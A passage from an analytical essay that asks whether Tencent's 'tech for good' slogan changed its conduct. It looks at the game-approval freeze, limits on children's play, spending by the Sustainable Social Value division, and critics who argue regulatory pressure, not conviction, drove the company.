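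The question is more pressing for Tencent because it releases versions of Hunyuan openly, and a company cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. The Chinese commitments mention open-source models but specify only "appropriate safety measures".

Outside checks on Tencent don't directly test whether its AI follows the slogan. Its cloud business is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which shows that an organisation has suitable procedures, not that a given model is safe. An outside firm also checked the 2025 governance report and gave limited assurance on it. The Chinese state requires many public AI services to file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment, so Tencent does not have the final say on everything it launches.

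The Chinese pledge may also become stricter. The July 2025 version adds a commitment to prevent risks from the most advanced AI, and the state-backed academy behind it plans to work with signatories on disclosure and testing, according to the security news site Secrss (2025). Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations became binding rules, so a regulator may well set the first severe-risk threshold that Tencent has to meet publicly.

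## Did the slogan change what Tencent does?

Tencent set up a division in 2021 to put the slogan into practice and has spent 15.7 billion yuan on its social projects. There is much less evidence that "tech for good" changed the games, video feeds and advertising that earn the company's money. The biggest change to those products, strict limits on how long children can play, came mainly from the state.

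### The freeze on new games

In 2018 Chinese regulators stopped approving new games for almost nine months. Games were Tencent's main business, and the investment bank Jefferies estimated its share of China's mobile games market at 42%. That August, Tencent blamed the freeze for its first quarterly fall in profit in nearly 13 years, as Roantree and Glenn reported for Reuters. Regulators also blocked Tencent's sales of the new game Monster Hunter: World, according to Fortune (2018).

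On 30 August the Ministry of Education published a plan to reduce short-sightedness in children, under which the publishing regulator would limit the number of new online games and the time young people spent on them. Tencent lost about $20 billion in market value the next day, leaving it worth over $160 billion less than at its January peak.

China's freeze on video game approvals ended in December, and Tencent's shares jumped more than 4% (Mateer, 2018, *Tencent Shares Surge on News That China Is Approving Video Games Again*). Three weeks later Guo spoke at the research institute's "Relaunch" meeting, and by November 2019 the slogan was in the mission statement. Besides regulation, Tencent also had to deal with rising costs in this period. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2019) thought investors had probably worried about the wrong thing, because the surprise was how fast costs had grown in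 video, payments and cloud computing.

### Limits on children's play

Tencent had started limiting children's play before the freeze. In July 2017 it announced daily limits for young players of Honour of Kings, a popular mobile game, after complaints that children were getting addicted. Around the same time, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the game "poison". The state later imposed much stricter rules.

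| Date | Measure | Who decided? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | Honour of Kings: one hour a day for under-12s, two hours for ages 12 to 18 | Tencent, under public criticism |
| 2017 | Tools for parents to limit hours and spending, or block games | Tencent |
| September 2018 | A system to identify minors and limit their daily play | Tencent, a week after the ministry's plan |
| November 2019 | All online games: 90 minutes a day, three hours on public holidays | The state |
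| September 2021 | All online games: 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only | The state |

Under Tencent's voluntary 2017 limits, a 15-year-old could play Honour of Kings for 14 hours a week. The compulsory 2021 rule allows a 15-year-old three hours in a normal week for all online games together.

Enforcement is partly Tencent's own choice. Its games check players' names against police records, as the state requires. Tencent says it also took the initiative in using face recognition and AI to catch children on adults' accounts. But regulators were also pressing companies about children's use of such accounts. Quartz's *China’s crackdown on video games is getting more serious* says Beijing summoned gaming companies in September 2021 after reports that online shops were renting accounts to minors.

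Tencent wrote in its July 2026 review of five years of social projects that more than 80 million families had used the parental tools. That figure does not measure how much less their children played.

It is hard to credit the slogan with the 2017 measures. Tencent began using it internally that year, but no source connects the two. Public anger is a simpler explanation. Zhu Rui, interviewed in the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business publication *Empowering Innovation*, recalls many media reports about addicted children around 2017, and parents angry that gaming companies did not protect their children. Zhu thinks public opinion often pushes companies to innovate for the good of society.

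### The 2021 strategy

On 19 April 2021, Ma and Tencent's whole top management wrote to all staff that "sustainable social value innovation" was now part of the company's core strategy. Tencent created a Sustainable Social Value (SSV) division and committed an initial 50 billion yuan. The initiative covered basic science, education, rural revitalisation, carbon neutrality, food, energy and water, emergency response, technology for older people, and digital tools for charities.

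The division absorbed Tencent's donation platform and its CSR department. Chen Juhong (Caitlyn Chen), a vice president who had run Tencent News, became its head. She had been a journalist before joining Tencent in 2006, according to the World Economic Forum's *Caitlyn Chen Juhong*. In its press release, Tencent described the division as a way to carry out the "tech for good" mission and said it would not judge the division by ordinary business targets. Small teams would develop projects in internal labs, and the successful ones would become separate studios. Projects did not have to earn a return, but Tencent wanted them to find ways to sustain themselves.

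Tencent traced the change to the pandemic. It had honoured nearly 100 teams and 12,000 employees for work on products such as health codes and video meetings, and its leaders said the length of that list had moved them deeply.

The announcement also came during a regulatory campaign against China's large technology companies. By July 2021 the market regulator had announced 22 fines of 500,000 yuan each (about $77,000), five of them against Tencent over merger deals, according to Feng's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference*. Such fines were negligible for a company of Tencent's size. A bigger threat was that Beijing might block its planned merger of two live-streaming companies, Huya and Douyu. Ma repeated the slogan in his speech at the Shanghai conference and did not mention the campaign.

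In the same year, Tencent started a programme for "common prosperity", the Party's term for spreading wealth more evenly. Ma's foreword to Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告（2021）* mentions the programme alongside the new division.

It is not known whether Guo helped design the strategy. Tencent's press release does not name him, and Tencent's profile of him lists no post in the division. As a member of top management, he presumably supported the letter. His clearest link to the strategy is the foundation he chairs. It had already put 1 billion yuan into the Xplorer Prize for young scientists, and it has since worked with the division on flood relief and a student competition for charitable uses of AI.

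### How much has Tencent spent?

After about five years, the 15.7 billion yuan is just under a third of the first 50 billion. Tencent set no deadline for the full amount in its announcement, so it has not broken a promise.

Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) records 2.57 billion yuan for the division and the common prosperity programme together for 2025, mainly donations and expenses. The figure for 2024 was the same, although revenue grew by 14% between the two years. At this rate, the rest of the 50 billion yuan would last about 13 years.

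The 2.57 billion yuan is a lot of money for schools and clinics, but it was only 0.3% of Tencent's revenue in 2025 and about 1% of its profit. Tencent's games in China brought in that much every six days. Its capital spending, much of it for AI, was 79 billion yuan, and it planned to spend over 36 billion on AI research and development in 2026, according to Yicai Global (2026). The comparison is a little unfair because the 2.57 billion may leave out engineers' time and computing power that other departments contribute.

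In its latest governance report, Tencent says it paid for social projects out of investment gains and kept the money separate from product research. It also excludes the spending from the adjusted profit figure it gives investors as a guide to its core operations. This accounting is reasonable but fits poorly with Ma's foreword to the 2025 social value report, where he calls social value a core strategy that should help form the base of the whole company.

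### How does Tencent measure the results?

The division judges its projects with a framework called SQI, for scale, quality and impact. Scale covers how many people a project reaches and whether others can copy it. Quality means that the project improves life for the people it is meant to help, at a reasonable cost. Impact is lasting change in a whole field, such as when other organisations adopt the project's method. Chen (2025), in *When Tech Meets Social Innovation*, writes that pilots should put quality first and that scale comes later.

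The fullest published example is an online platform through which volunteers teach children in rural schools. Tencent spent half a year building it and tried it in nine schools, then in 200. Before expanding further, the team required over 90% of schools to use it again and over 90% of volunteers to be satisfied and active. The team also cut the cost per volunteer by 80% compared with traditional volunteer teaching. Within three years the platform reached more than 4,500 schools. As evidence of impact, Tencent reports that nearly half of the organisations in this field now teach digitally, and that one charity expanded from five schools to 213.

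Holding back expansion until a pilot works is sensible, and better than what many charities do. But none of the published numbers show whether the children learned anything. A school with no music teacher may keep using free lessons even if they are poor.

Most of the totals in the five-year review measure reach rather than results, such as 700,000 women screened for breast and cervical cancer and 432 scientists funded. Chen does report a result for the emergency network, which lets a doctor guide bystanders by video until an ambulance arrives. She writes that survival rates in its pilot cities rose from 2% to 17%. It would still help to know how Tencent chose the cities and what else changed in them.

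The framework belongs to the division. Tencent does not appear to publish anything similar for its games or video feeds, which affect many more people.

### What critics say about the motive

Zhou's article for Huxiu is the best-known early criticism. Schneider's translation dates it to 24 July 2019, but TechNode's *Tencent wants to do good* (2019) dates it to 25 June. The June date must be right, because the TechNode article was online by 12 July. Zhou complained that Tencent had never fully explained the slogan, but Ma had announced it in a post only about seven weeks earlier. Tencent explained it at more length that November.

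Zhou's other criticism, that the slogan leaned towards government relations from the start, has held up better, though the evidence Zhou gave for it is thin, mainly Si's article in the Party press. Zhou also suspected a commercial motive. Growth in the Chinese internet industry had slowed and new users had become expensive to win, so a company that kept disappointing its existing users would lose them to competitors. Schneider, introducing the translation, thought Tencent's social responsibility work was for now focused "more on appeasing the government than the people".

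The main academic study, Li and Zhang's *Technology for Good?* (*Social Media + Society*, 2025), reaches a similar view. Li and Zhang used documentary research and expert interviews to examine how Tencent responded to tighter regulation. They call the company an "institutional chameleon" that reorganised itself, including by creating the SSV division, to strengthen its legitimacy. They accept that the projects have brought some social benefits, but find that the division's work is increasingly a way for Tencent to expand its business, using its vast infrastructure to profit from the society it says it supports.

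Tencent's own reports give some support to the business claim. In 2025 it trained rural sellers, who opened 350 shops inside WeChat and took more than 600,000 orders worth over 30 million yuan. The shops brought the farmers customers and gave Tencent merchants who depend on its shops and payment system. The sums are still trivial for Tencent, so the training is better evidence of where such projects could lead than of why the company started them.

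The study uses documents and interviews, which can show that Tencent reorganised as regulation tightened and how it justified the change. They are weaker evidence of its motives, because executives may not speak frankly about what they believed.

Tencent does not deny that it benefits, and argues in the governance report that combining social and commercial value protects the company's long-term value. Ma wrote in the 2021 report that slower growth was a chance to concentrate on users, technology and social responsibility, and that a company that did so would keep evolving for longer. Tencent also presented its responsibility report for 2018 as a response to "stakeholders' higher expectations". The company's argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks good works must be unprofitable, but it does not answer Li and Zhang, because staying on good terms with regulators also helps protect a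 company's long-term value.

### Conviction or pressure?

Both motives could be real, and different people at Tencent probably had different ones. But the two would have different effects on when the company acts, where it spends and what it does to profitable products.

If conviction was the main cause, the work should have begun before the pressure, and to some extent it did. The research institute used the slogan in public in January 2018, about two months before the freeze began, so the freeze cannot have prompted it, although the anger about Honour of Kings in 2017 could have. The expensive steps came later, and their timing is more consistent with a response to pressure. Tencent changed its mission within a year of the end of the freeze and created the division in the middle of the 2021 campaign. But it spent as much on social projects in 2025 as in 2024, more than one would expect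 from a company that only wanted to get through a bad year.

The choice of causes is also some evidence of pressure. Tencent says the division works where the state's concerns, society's benefit and the company's strengths overlap, and rural revitalisation and carbon neutrality were government priorities before they were Tencent's. This evidence is limited, because poor villages and climate change are real problems, and a sincere company would also want local governments to cooperate. A few projects have no obvious political use. After employees found birds in 2022 that had flown into its office windows, Tencent began fitting film to the glass to prevent collisions.

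Tencent's profitable products are the best test, since a company that believes in its slogan should sometimes give up income without being forced to. There are some small examples. In September 2025, WeChat stopped reclaiming long-inactive accounts so that families could keep a dead relative's messages. Companies normally reclaim such accounts to save money, and no regulator seems to have asked for the change. Tencent also told investors that it shows far fewer advertisements than its competitors, though this may just be good business if it keeps users from leaving.

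However, Tencent's highlights for 2025 include a rise of more than 20% in the total time people spent on WeChat's video feed, partly because of better recommendation algorithms. A company that took its slogan seriously as a call to examine itself would at least ask how much of that time its users regretted. In children's gaming, where the harm was best known, Tencent's own limits were several times looser than those the state later imposed.

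On balance, pressure explains the size and timing of Tencent's actions better than conviction does, though conviction probably explains why the research institute had a slogan ready when the company needed one. No example has turned up of Tencent adopting a limit on adults' viewing or spending that cost it significant money and that no regulator had asked for. Such a limit would be good evidence that the slogan had influenced the company's main products.
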